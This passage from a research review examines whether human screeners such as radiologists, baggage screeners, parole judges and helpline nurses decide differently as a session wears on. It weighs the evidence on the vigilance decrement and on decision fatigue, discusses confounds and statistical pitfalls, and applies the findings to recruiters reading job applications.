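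If the order has to stay as it is, two screeners can read the same pile from opposite ends. Suppose the pile holds 120 applications and both screeners become one point stricter with every twenty they read. The screener who starts at the top will score the first application about six points higher than the other, who reads it last. For the last application, the gap is reversed. The candidate's quality doesn't affect the gap because both screeners are judging the same person. If the later candidates were weaker and neither screener drifted, both would give them the same low scores.

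The English trial described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* used this arrangement on a large scale. A computer randomly assigned each batch of mammograms to one of four conditions: both readers forwards, both backwards, or one each way with either reader going forwards. The readers couldn't tell whether a colleague was reading in the same direction. The trial aimed to catch more cancers by having the two readers at their best on different women, but its design also let Taylor-Phillips and colleagues show that recall rates fell during the session whichever direction the batch was read in. Their main analysis used only the first reader's decisions, because at most centres the second reader could see what the first had decided.

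A recruiter may put an awkward application aside and return to it at the end of the session. The last part of the session then contains more hard cases, so the recruiter will seem slower and less accurate there. Randomising the order doesn't solve this if the recruiter can rearrange it. Researchers can solve it by recording the order that the computer assigned and analysing every case by its assigned position. This was the plan for the main results of the English trial, where readers could skip a case and return to it later, although the planners expected them to do so only about once in 500 cases. In the later study of drift, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues left out the cases that readers had moved, then put them back to check that the conclusions held.

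**Screeners who choose when to stop.** Suppose one recruiter passes 10% of applicants and always takes a break after 40, while another passes 4% and reads 120 without stopping. Neither recruiter drifts, but their combined records show a pass rate of 7% for the first 40 positions and 4% after that, because only the stricter recruiter is left. A screener term in the regression corrects for this, but not for a recruiter who stops early on bad days. That recruiter's late positions all come from good days, which hides real drift.

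Because screeners chose when to stop, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed only sessions of at least a given length, so that the same sessions contributed to every position up to that minimum. They repeated the analysis for different minimum lengths. This does not show how the people who stopped early would have done if they had continued. To find that out, researchers have to set the session length themselves, as Ling and colleagues did in their comparison of schedules.

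Many records show when a decision was made but not how long the person had been working. Time of day is a poor substitute for time worked, because both the cases and the people working may change during the day. On a Swedish advice line, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 19.3% at about six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues, who studied the line, think this rise is more likely due to a change in the callers than to decision fatigue, perhaps because ordinary clinics had closed. Palermo's evening raters were slightly less accurate than the day raters, even though their shifts were nearly three hours shorter.

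Overlapping shifts, like those in the Swedish study, make it possible to separate the effect of time worked from the effect of time of day. Calls went to whoever was free, so nurses ending a shift and nurses starting one had the same mix of callers at the same time of day. The same nurses worked both the earlier and later shifts on different days, so it is unlikely that one group was naturally stricter.

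Drift can also be measured over a shorter period by comparing calls before and after a break. Andersson and colleagues compared runs of at least five calls, no more than five minutes apart, on each side of a pause of 8 to 40 minutes. The time of day hardly changes between the two runs. But if 15 minutes isn't enough to recover, tired nurses will look the same before and after, and the method won't detect their fatigue. The pause may not have been a rest either, since the call log didn't record whether nurses were having a coffee or doing paperwork.

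Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can find apparent drift where there is none, because they have many reasonable options. They must decide what counts as a break, which outcome to use, how to measure tiredness and which sessions to leave out. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) defined a break as more than an hour without a reported case, then compared the first ten cases after it with the next ten. The 2024 study's main definition was 20 minutes. If there is no drift and researchers try 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

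The vagueness of decision fatigue theory makes this worse. Andersson and colleagues point out that tired nurses might ask fewer questions, which would shorten calls, or need more time to take in the answers, which would lengthen them. Researchers who hadn't committed to a prediction could take either result as support for the theory.

Preregistration means publishing predictions and methods before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot choose them to fit the results. Andersson and colleagues used an earlier set of 203,100 judgements to explore which comparisons were sound. They then fixed their hypotheses, exclusion rules and the strength of evidence they would require, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data. When it is too late to preregister, researchers can at least show the result under every reasonable definition, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues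 did with five minimum lengths for a break, from ten minutes to eight hours. Readers can then see whether the finding depends on one definition, though they must still trust that the researchers reported every analysis they ran.

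## Do people searching for rare targets miss more as time passes?

Researchers have studied drift longest in tasks where people watch for something rare. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a test in which a clock hand moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped two steps at once, and observers watched for these double jumps for two hours. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, a pattern that later studies have often found. This decline in the detection of rare targets is called the vigilance decrement.

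An observer whose attention lapses during a double jump in Mackworth's test has missed it for good, whereas a mammogram or an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener decides. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) make this distinction in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* and add that a brief lapse need not cause an error when the image stays on the screen. Mackworth's result may therefore not apply to people who work at their own pace, as recruiters do.

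### Overload, underload or a higher bar

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) summarises the two traditional explanations for why detection declines over time. According to the overload account, keeping watch uses up a limited supply of attention. If so, detection should decline more steeply when items arrive faster, as laboratory studies have found. According to the underload account, monotony lets the mind wander, and people miss targets when their attention lapses.

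A third possibility is that observers start to need stronger evidence before they report a target, even though they can still tell targets from non-targets as well as before. Someone who has seen almost no targets for an hour has good reason to expect few in the next. Buser and colleagues favour a related theory, which Rubinstein proposed in 2020, that people save effort on tasks that seldom reward it, so they speed up and report targets less often.

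Recent laboratory work has weakened the case for a loss of sensitivity over time. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared the first and last parts of a visual task in 99 young adults, and found a higher bar for reporting a target, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last part. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* then used noisy images at a forced pace of 40 a minute, which should have made a loss of sensitivity more likely. It found that the bar rose and lapses became more common, but it also found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A re-analysis of older data traced another apparent loss to a badly specified statistical model.

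### Professionals taking tests

Airport screeners show a similar pattern in simulations. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed data from 66 working screeners who inspected simulated bags for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Hits and false alarms both fell, while sensitivity did not change. The screeners also spent less time searching each image after the first hour. The data were grouped by hour, so they could not show a drop within the first half hour.

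In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested screeners for an hour. False alarms fell from the first 20 minutes to the second, and the screeners kept getting faster. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress than those who took breaks.

Results from radiology are less consistent. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six studies in which radiologists and other trained readers worked through test sets of 27 to 100 cases. Wherever the researchers had timings, readers got faster, by 9% to 23%. The changes in accuracy differed:

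| Test set | Abnormal cases detected | Normal cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest X-rays | down 8 points | up 5 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | down 1 point (not significant) | up 27 points |
| 50 mammograms | down 7 points (not significant) | up 7 points (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | up 15 points | up 8 points |

In the sixth study, of 100 chest CT scans, detection fell by 41 points, by far the largest drop. Readers rated 10% of the abnormal scans as certainly clear in the first quarter of the session and 41% in the last. Half the scans contained nodules, so rarity probably does not explain the fall. It may matter more that the software scrolled through every scan at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult one.

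A reading test with breast MRI scans, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, also found that accuracy tended to fall when readers read more than 50 scans in a batch.

Results from test sets may not apply to ordinary work, because the readers know that no patient will suffer if they miss something. In their 2024 study of English screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of them from real workplaces. One of the four followed 16 radar operators handling live air traffic with simulated targets mixed in, and found no decrement.

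### Breast screening in Norway

Backmann and colleagues studied 148 radiologists who read the mammograms of 610,104 women between 2012 and 2018. Two radiologists independently scored each examination from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sent it to a joint discussion. A false alarm here means a score of 2 or more for a woman in whom the programme then found no cancer, even if it didn't call her back. A batch ended when the radiologist entered no score for at least 15 minutes.

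Between the 10th and the 100th examination in a batch, the cancers radiologists flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, and false alarms fell from 54 to 46 per 1,000. (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise the fall in false alarms in the same study as 10 per 1,000, or 19%.) Median reading time was 35 seconds at the 10th examination and 23 seconds at the 150th.

The fall in cancers found may partly reflect the order in which radiologists read the cases. Some radiologists seem to have learned from colleagues which mammograms looked suspicious, and read those first. Radiologists flagged cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 of the first three examinations in a batch, compared with 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Among examinations read singly rather than in a batch, the rate was 48 per 1,000. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three positions from their models, but moving a suspicious case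 up to fifth place, for example, would still leave fewer cancers among the later examinations.

The records also omit cancers that both radiologists missed. Backmann and colleagues could count a miss only when the other radiologist flagged the cancer. These recorded misses rose by 0.04 per 1,000, about a fifth of the fall in cancers found. The rest of the fall could be due to cancers that both radiologists missed, or to there being fewer cancers late in the batch.

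### Breast screening in England

The English study had better information on misses, because it included cancers found in the three years after screening. As experts read 200 women's cases without a break, which took most of them more than two hours, recalls and reading times fell, but neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity changed significantly.

This does not rule out a small loss. In the statistical model, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five women read (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over a hundred women, this compounds to a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The Norwegian fall of about 5% is well inside that interval, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

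The English data came from the trial planned in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Having the two experts read a batch in opposite orders did not change the number of cancers found. Half the batches held mammograms from 35 women or fewer, which may have been too few for performance to decline.

Recalls and reading times fell regardless of the order in which experts read the batch, so the decline did not come from seeing women with more suspicious mammograms first. The published comparison covers only the first 60 women, so it is weaker evidence about the longest sessions, in which experts read several batches in a row.

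The experts' freedom to choose their own breaks is harder to correct for, because the data for the latest positions come only from sessions in which an expert felt able to continue. The results support the researchers' advice to let experts choose when to rest, but they do not show that an expert who had to read 200 women's images without stopping would do as well.

### Baggage at airports

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work, so researchers have tested whether longer sessions are safe. Real weapons are too rare to study, but many airports use software that inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener spots each one and immediately tells the screener the result.

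Whether screeners miss more as time passes seems to depend on their pace. Buser and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez in which screeners who inspected few bags a minute detected a steady share of threats. Among those who inspected more than 5.4 bags a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

In their own four-month field study, Buser and colleagues allowed 22 screeners to work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Detection fell over the longer sessions only when the workload was high, which was the case for about 15% of images. The two groups' average detection rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. However, the first group could stop early, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. They said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about half-hour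 sessions than about hour-long ones.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) covered 642,035 inserted threats and 1,482 screeners at one European airport. Detection fell during sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell faster under a high workload, but the effect was tiny. At a typical detection rate of 87%, each standard deviation of extra time on task lowered detection by about 0.3 percentage points. By comparison, the detection rate of a screener one standard deviation below average was about seven points lower than a typical colleague's. Working in a quiet room away from the passengers improved detection slightly but did not slow the decline.

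Neither study can show whether sensitivity fell. Latscha and colleagues had no data on false alarms. Buser and colleagues knew how many bags the screeners rejected, but not how many of those contained a forbidden item such as a water bottle. An American study could have helped, since it recorded hits and false alarms from 187 officers who inspected simulated bags for two hours without a break. When Speed, Silva and colleagues (2019) later presented the work, they explained the methods but said they could not share the results.

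Latscha and colleagues found that, as a session went on, screeners spent less time on bags in which they missed a threat, but hardly any less on bags in which they found one. This pattern makes more sense if screeners were giving up the search sooner than if their attention was running out. Declining attention should not make misses faster.

### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and colleagues developed the multiple-decision model to explain why people miss rare targets. In the model, a searcher picks a spot in the image and decides whether it looks enough like a target to report. If it doesn't, the searcher moves to another spot, and continues until further looking no longer seems worthwhile. When targets are rare, people both demand more evidence at each spot and stop looking sooner. In one baggage experiment described in the 2014 radiology review, novices missed more targets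 as the session went on when 2% of bags contained a target, but not when targets were common.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that time on task has the same two effects, which would explain the English results. Experienced readers may miss few additional cancers when they search for less time, because they can often sense within a quarter of a second that a mammogram is abnormal and look first in the most likely places. In Norway, Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the effect of position on cancers found.

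The Norwegian results also fit a change in the bar. Backmann and colleagues did not report d' or c, but both can be worked out from their estimates of sensitivity and specificity:

| Position in batch | Cancers detected, as share of those either radiologist flagged | Healthy women correctly cleared | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
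| 200th | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue barely changes, but they require steadily more evidence. The missing cancers make the first column too high, so the exact values of d' are less reliable than the trend.

The same rise in the threshold for flagging a woman could produce a detectable drop in cancers found in Norway but not in England. A higher threshold excludes borderline cases, few of which are cancers. By the 100th examination, Norwegian radiologists were flagging about eight fewer healthy women and 0.2 fewer women with cancer per 1,000, or one fewer cancer for every 40 fewer false alarms. English recalls fell by about ten per 1,000 over the first hundred women. At the Norwegian ratio, that would mean finding about 0.24 fewer cancers per 1,000, out of roughly eight. This 3% fall is too small for the English study to have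 detected reliably.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer another explanation, that English experts start with a lower threshold and recall women with only minimal signs. If so, hardly any of the borderline cases will be cancers, and readers who raise their threshold will miss almost no additional cancers. This is plausible but hard to check, because the two countries differ in how often they screen women and in the women's underlying risk. Under either explanation, the data from both countries give little reason to think that readers lost their ability to recognise cancer.

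### From scans to candidates

Suitable candidates are usually less rare than cancers, so a recruiter has less reason than a radiologist to expect the next case to be a no. If people become stricter because targets are rare, the effect should be weaker in hiring. But recruiters, unlike radiologists, have a limited number of places to fill, and one who has filled five of six halfway through the pile may become very particular about the sixth.

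A higher bar is also likely to miss more targets in hiring than in cancer screening, because more of the borderline cases are targets. Suppose that 5% of applicants are suitable, and that true suitability and the noise in a single reading each have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example. An applicant who scores exactly 70 then has about a one-in-eight chance of being suitable. In the Norwegian data, only about one in 40 of the cases that radiologists stopped flagging was a cancer.

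Faster reading could also be riskier with applications, which nobody in these studies read. An expert's first impression of a mammogram may be a much better guide than a recruiter's first impression of a CV. A recruiter who stops after the first page will miss any relevant experience on the second.

Recruiters also lack the instant feedback that baggage screeners get when they miss an inserted threat, so they could become steadily stricter without noticing.

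## Do professionals decide differently late in a session?

Radiologists and baggage screeners look for something that is either there or not. Judges, nurses and recruiters more often choose between options, one of which is usually easier or safer. A judge can leave a prisoner in jail, a nurse on a helpline can send the caller to a doctor, and a recruiter can reject the applicant. According to the decision fatigue hypothesis, professionals choose the easy option more often the longer they have been deciding. The best-known evidence for this comes from parole hearings in Israel, and some of the best evidence against it comes from a Swedish telephone advice line. Neither setting involves hiring.

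### The parole hearings

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge ruled on about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

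The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the break, the share returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues still found this pattern after allowing for the severity of the crime, time served, previous prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. All eight judges granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end.

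The fall to almost zero depends partly on a few long sessions. Judges took their morning break after anything from two to 28 cases, so few rulings come from the latest positions. The published graph covers 95% of the cases in each session. If it covered 80%, the drop would be about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that mentally drained judges prefer to leave things as they are, which means keeping the prisoner in jail. Refusing does seem to have been less work, since refusals averaged 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for grants. When the researchers included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in one model, only the number of cases predicted refusals. Making decisions may therefore matter more than the passing of time, but the two rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

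The data do not show that hunger caused the pattern, though the study became famous as evidence about hungry judges. The researchers did not measure tiredness or hunger, and because every break was a meal, they could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. None of the 16 board members who answered a survey had noticed the pattern. Fifteen thought the order of cases made no difference, and the other thought prisoners did better later in a session.

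### Other explanations for the drop

The drop is evidence of drift only if weaker cases did not tend to come later in the session. Danziger and colleagues argue that the order depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers could not follow the hearings from their waiting room, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this in a letter the same year. Glöckner (2016) summarises the exchange in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. The boards also sometimes tried to finish all the cases from one prison before they stopped. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline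 remained when they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was as steep as before. Glöckner thinks it unlikely that it was.

Glöckner's own objection is that a judge who wants to stop after about an hour may avoid starting a case that would overrun. Because grants take longer than refusals, the cases left until after the break would then include more than their share of grants.

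Glöckner simulated a judge who hears only cases that fit in the time left in a session, using 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. With five minutes left, 12% of the deserving cases would fit, compared with 46% of the others, so only about 13% of the cases the judge could still hear would end in a favourable ruling. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 45% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, although the judge never got tired or changed standards.

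This explanation requires the judge to know roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case, but Glöckner suggests that the amount of paperwork or the identity of the lawyer might be enough to guess from. Glöckner also simulated a judge who could not guess and stopped after running over time. The false decline disappeared, but a drop of about 15 points returned when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases, as the original study had, and made successive rulings slightly similar.

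The simulation only partly explains the observed pattern. Its sessions start at a rate of 45%, below the observed 65%. It explains the high rate first thing in the morning especially poorly, because a judge is unlikely to hold a case over from the previous day. Glöckner estimates that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, so order could still have a real but smaller effect.

In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that the order was random, and tested whether mental depletion fits the original data. If granting parole depletes a judge more than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one. In the data as a whole, such judges were more likely to grant it. When the researchers allowed each judge to tire differently, the evidence against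 the theory was strong for only some of the judges.

Daljord and colleagues' test assumes that a judge's leniency does not change from one session to the next. If a judge was in a generous mood all morning, or heard a run of strong cases, early grants would tend to be followed by more grants, which could hide the draining effect of each one. They conclude that the theory that grants drain judges has little support, but that some broader form of fatigue could still explain the decline.

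### A second set of parole rulings

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the original researchers, analysed new data from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The data covered 804 parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share granted again fell during each session, but only from about 60% to around 30%. A prisoner's chance fell by about 1.4 percentage points with each place further back in the queue, or about 14 points between the first prisoner and the eleventh. The researchers included the last cases of every session, which may be one reason the drop was smaller.

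They also tested both objections. Of the 12 characteristics they checked, only having a lawyer clearly varied with the order. Prisoners who came later were less likely to have one, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of only about three points in the parole rate. The effect of order also appeared both among prisoners with a lawyer and among those without.

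If judges were saving long cases for after the break, hearings would have been longer at the start of a session, but their length hardly varied over the session. The decline also remained, though somewhat smaller, when the researchers left out the last three cases of each session. These checks make it unlikely that either objection explains the whole effect. Data from other boards and from an independent team would still be useful. The researchers cannot share their own data because of a confidentiality agreement with the courts.

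Meier and colleagues also used data on which prisoners had returned to prison by 2013 to examine whether the late refusals were mistakes. Prisoners were about one percentage point more likely to return for each place further back in the queue. Their explanation is that early release reduces reoffending, which would mean that judges were too harsh late in a session. They estimate that parole cut the chance of returning by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points to more than 100.

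The decline in parole could also arise if prisoners with worse prospects came later for reasons that the files do not record. They would then get parole less often and reoffend more often even if the judges decided the same way throughout the session. Meier and colleagues calculate that these unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the decline. The recorded differences include most of what judges must consider by law, which makes this explanation less plausible, but a random order of cases would give stronger evidence against it.

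Other courts do not all show the same pattern. Meier and colleagues cite a study by Plonsky and colleagues of asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. They also cite work by Cho and colleagues, who used the change to summer time to show that judges rule more harshly when they are short of sleep. This suggests that tiredness affects judges, but a bad night's sleep affects the whole day and need not cause drift within a session. A moderate decline on the Israeli boards is fairly well supported, but there is much less reason to expect one wherever people judge cases in a row.

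### Nurses on the telephone

Helplines have an advantage over courts for this research because callers do not choose how long the nurse has been working. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline. The cautious option, arranging for the caller to see another health professional that day, was the safest for the patient but the most expensive for the health service.

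The odds that a nurse chose the cautious option rose by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call since the nurse's last break. The odds rose by 49% on average between the end of one break and the start of the next. A nurse who chose the cautious option for half of callers right after a break would therefore choose it for about 60% by the next break. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

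The Swedish study by Andersson and colleagues covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, but its main tests used two much smaller subsets, where tired and fresh nurses were most comparable. The first was 9,648 calls from the weekday overlap between shifts, when both groups of nurses took callers from the same pool. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been there for 0.6 hours and had taken about four. The second was about 3,800 calls on either side of a break.

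The researchers hypothesized that tired nurses would give their usual ratings more often and would rate calls as more urgent. They worked out each nurse's usual rating separately for each type of complaint, such as chest pain. They expected more urgent ratings because a nurse who would have to ask more questions to rule out something serious can save effort, and stay on the safe side, by rating the call as urgent.

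| Prediction | Comparison | Estimated effect of more work (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More habitual ratings | End of morning shift v. start of afternoon shift | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| More habitual ratings | Before v. after a break | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| More urgent ratings | End of morning shift v. start of afternoon shift | Up 0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
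| More urgent ratings | Before v. after a break | Down 0.04 standard deviations (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one in the predicted direction. Before breaks, when nurses should have been more tired, both estimates were in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue predicts. At the end of the morning shift, nurses rated calls 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. That is equivalent to moving one call in 14 up by a step, and the top of the interval is equivalent to moving one in seven.

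The nurses' other behaviour also showed little sign of fatigue. They consulted colleagues or outside experts about equally often whether they were tired or fresh. Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it, but slightly shorter at the end of the morning shift than at the start of the afternoon one.

The Bayes factors for the overlapping shifts probably overstate the evidence against an effect. A Bayes factor depends on how big an effect the researchers expect if there is one, and Andersson and colleagues describe a range so wide that a small real effect would look much like no effect. For the urgency ratings, more than two-thirds of that range consists of effects larger than the whole scale.

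The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If one expects effects of about that size, a rough calculation changes the factor of 22 against more urgent ratings to about 1.4 in favour of them, which is hardly evidence either way. The factor of 67 against habitual ratings falls to about 2. Both comparisons around breaks would still favour no effect by about ten to one or more.

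The intervals show more clearly what the study rules out. The effect of 0.2 was half of what Persson and colleagues had found at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift. No change close to that size occurred on the advice line.

The Swedish and Scottish results conflict less than they seem to. Neither study found an effect of time since the start of the shift, which the Swedish study tested using overlapping shifts. A nurse six and a half hours into a shift may have just come back from a break. The studies disagree about what happens between breaks, where the Swedish study has about as many calls as the Scottish one but half as many nurses.

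The two studies do seem to differ on that point. If a nurse takes eight calls between breaks, the last five come only three places later on average than the first five. At the Scottish rate, a three-place difference would raise the odds of a cautious choice by about 17%, or roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The upper end of the Swedish interval is 0.02 standard deviations. This comparison is approximate because the studies measured different outcomes. The Swedish nurses also used software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady.

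In Andersson and colleagues' pilot data, every comparison of overlapping shifts or of calls around breaks favoured no effect by more than 45 to one, even though ratings by time of day looked like decision fatigue. In the main data, nurses on afternoon and night shifts also seemed to give the top rating more often later in the shift. A change in the callers is a more likely cause of such patterns than fatigue, but the researchers point out that somebody could have presented them as decision fatigue in good faith.

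A caller's treatment probably depended more on which nurse answered than on how long that nurse had been working. Among the middle half of the nurses, the share of calls given the top rating ranged from 11.5% to 19.5%. Part of this gap arose because some nurses worked mostly nights, when callers may have been more seriously ill.

### Why a review of the field sounds more positive

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, including 72 quantitative studies. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they tested for decision fatigue. The effects appeared in diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment. Maier and colleagues treat decision fatigue as a real problem that needs a better definition, whereas Andersson and colleagues doubt that it has much practical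 importance as a general effect.

If there were no effect anywhere and every test were sound, only about 5% of tests would be significant, so 45% is far too high to be due to chance. But according to Andersson and colleagues, most studies of decision fatigue analysed existing records without preregistration, so changes in the patients or a flexible choice of analysis could account for some of the significant results. Analysing the Swedish data by time of day, for example, could have added a positive result to the count, while comparing the overlapping shifts could have added a negative one.

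A count of significant results also doesn't measure the size of the effects. A very large study can detect a shift too small to matter, and a small study can miss an important one. The 45% could come from a modest effect that exists nearly everywhere but that many studies were too small to find, or a large effect in a few kinds of work.

The two teams also use different tests for fatigue. Maier and colleagues define it as a shift towards less effortful decisions, which covers a lot of behaviour. Researchers have used decision fatigue to explain why, later in the day, doctors prescribe more antibiotics, surgeons recommend fewer operations, and nurses send more callers to a doctor. Each explanation is plausible, but researchers can often call whichever option became more common the easy one. Andersson and colleagues instead named the easy option before they saw the data.

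The Swedish result deserves more weight than the number of positive studies in judging whether professionals in general decide differently after a few hours. It is weaker evidence about particular decisions, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who asks for one. Andersson and colleagues accept that there may be a smaller effect, or one limited to certain kinds of work.

### Why deciding for hours might change a choice

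The original explanation for the parole results was ego depletion, the theory that choices and self-control use up a limited mental resource, which rest, food or a good mood can restore. In a typical experiment, psychologists give one group a demanding task and another an easy one, then compare how the two groups do on a second task.

This theory has lost much of its support. Glöckner reports that a meta-analysis corrected for unpublished results put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. In a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, it was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Daljord and colleagues note that psychologists still argue about how to interpret that replication. The original parole drop corresponds to an effect of 1.96, nearly 50 times the replication's estimate. A morning of hearings is more tiring than a short laboratory task, but that difference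 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

If ego depletion were right, and decisions used up a limited mental resource, a recruiter's decisions would change over a session depending on how hard the earlier ones were. Twenty borderline candidates would use up more of the resource than twenty obvious rejections, so the next borderline candidate would do worse after them. The recruiter would reject more people because rejecting someone needs less justification than passing them, and their rejection rate would return to normal after lunch.

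Many psychologists now think that people find mental effort unpleasant and make it when they think it is worthwhile. If they are right, a recruiter can still read the hundredth application carefully, but doing so feels worse than it did at the start, and the recruiter would rather do something else. The recruiter will then skim less when filling an important post or when a manager will check the decisions, even without a rest. If ego depletion were right, the recruiter would still be short of the mental resource needed to read carefully.

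Andersson and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to have hidden an effect in the Swedish study, because people at work cannot freely adjust their effort to how they feel. Nurses are motivated by the risk that someone could die if they miss an emergency, and that risk also makes the work hard to do casually.

Rational inattention, a theory from economics, gives the idea of effort as a cost a mathematical form. Information improves a decision, but acquiring it and thinking about it are costly, so a sensible person stops when more information is no longer worth the effort. Someone who gathers less information has to rely more on what they already believed. Andersson and colleagues treated fatigue as a rise in the cost of information, which is why they expected tired nurses to give their usual ratings more often. For a recruiter who either passes or rejects each candidate, the theory gives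 this formula:

log odds of passing = log odds of the usual pass rate + (value of passing − value of rejecting) ÷ cost of information

Suppose 5% of applicants are suitable, and a correct decision is worth five units more than a mistake, for suitable and unsuitable applicants alike. If the effort of gathering information is 1, the best policy passes 4.4% of all applicants and 87% of the suitable ones. If tiredness raises that effort to 1.25, the best policy passes 3.3% of all applicants and only 65% of the suitable ones. Very few unsuitable people pass in either case. Once the effort reaches about 1.7, the recruiter does best to reject everyone without reading their applications, because finding the few suitable people is no longer worth it.

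In this example, the recruiter becomes stricter and worse at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The Norwegian radiologists match only the first part of this prediction, because they became stricter but lost hardly any sensitivity.

Rational inattention and ego depletion also make different predictions about recruiters who usually say yes, such as the technical recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study, who passed 62% of résumés. Rational inattention predicts that if information became harder to take in, they would lean towards their usual answer and pass more people, including more who are unsuitable. Ego depletion predicts that as they ran out of a mental resource, they would pass fewer, provided rejecting was the easy option. An employer could test this by randomising the order of applications for two kinds of job, one where most applicants pass and one where few do, and comparing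 how the pass rates change over a session.

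## How do earlier candidates affect the judgement of later ones?

The previous application may affect how a recruiter judges the next one, even when the recruiter is not tired. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, found that the previous candidate influenced interviewers most in their first few interviews, when they should have been freshest. Effects like this complicate research on fatigue, because they can make scores fall when a screener is not tired or keep them level when the screener is tired.

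### Comparisons, expectations and quotas

A contrast effect pushes a candidate's score away from the previous candidate's. In the earlier example, the same application scored 69 after an outstanding one and 75 after a very weak one. Assimilation pulls the score towards the previous candidate's, so that application would score 75 after the outstanding one and 69 after the very weak one.

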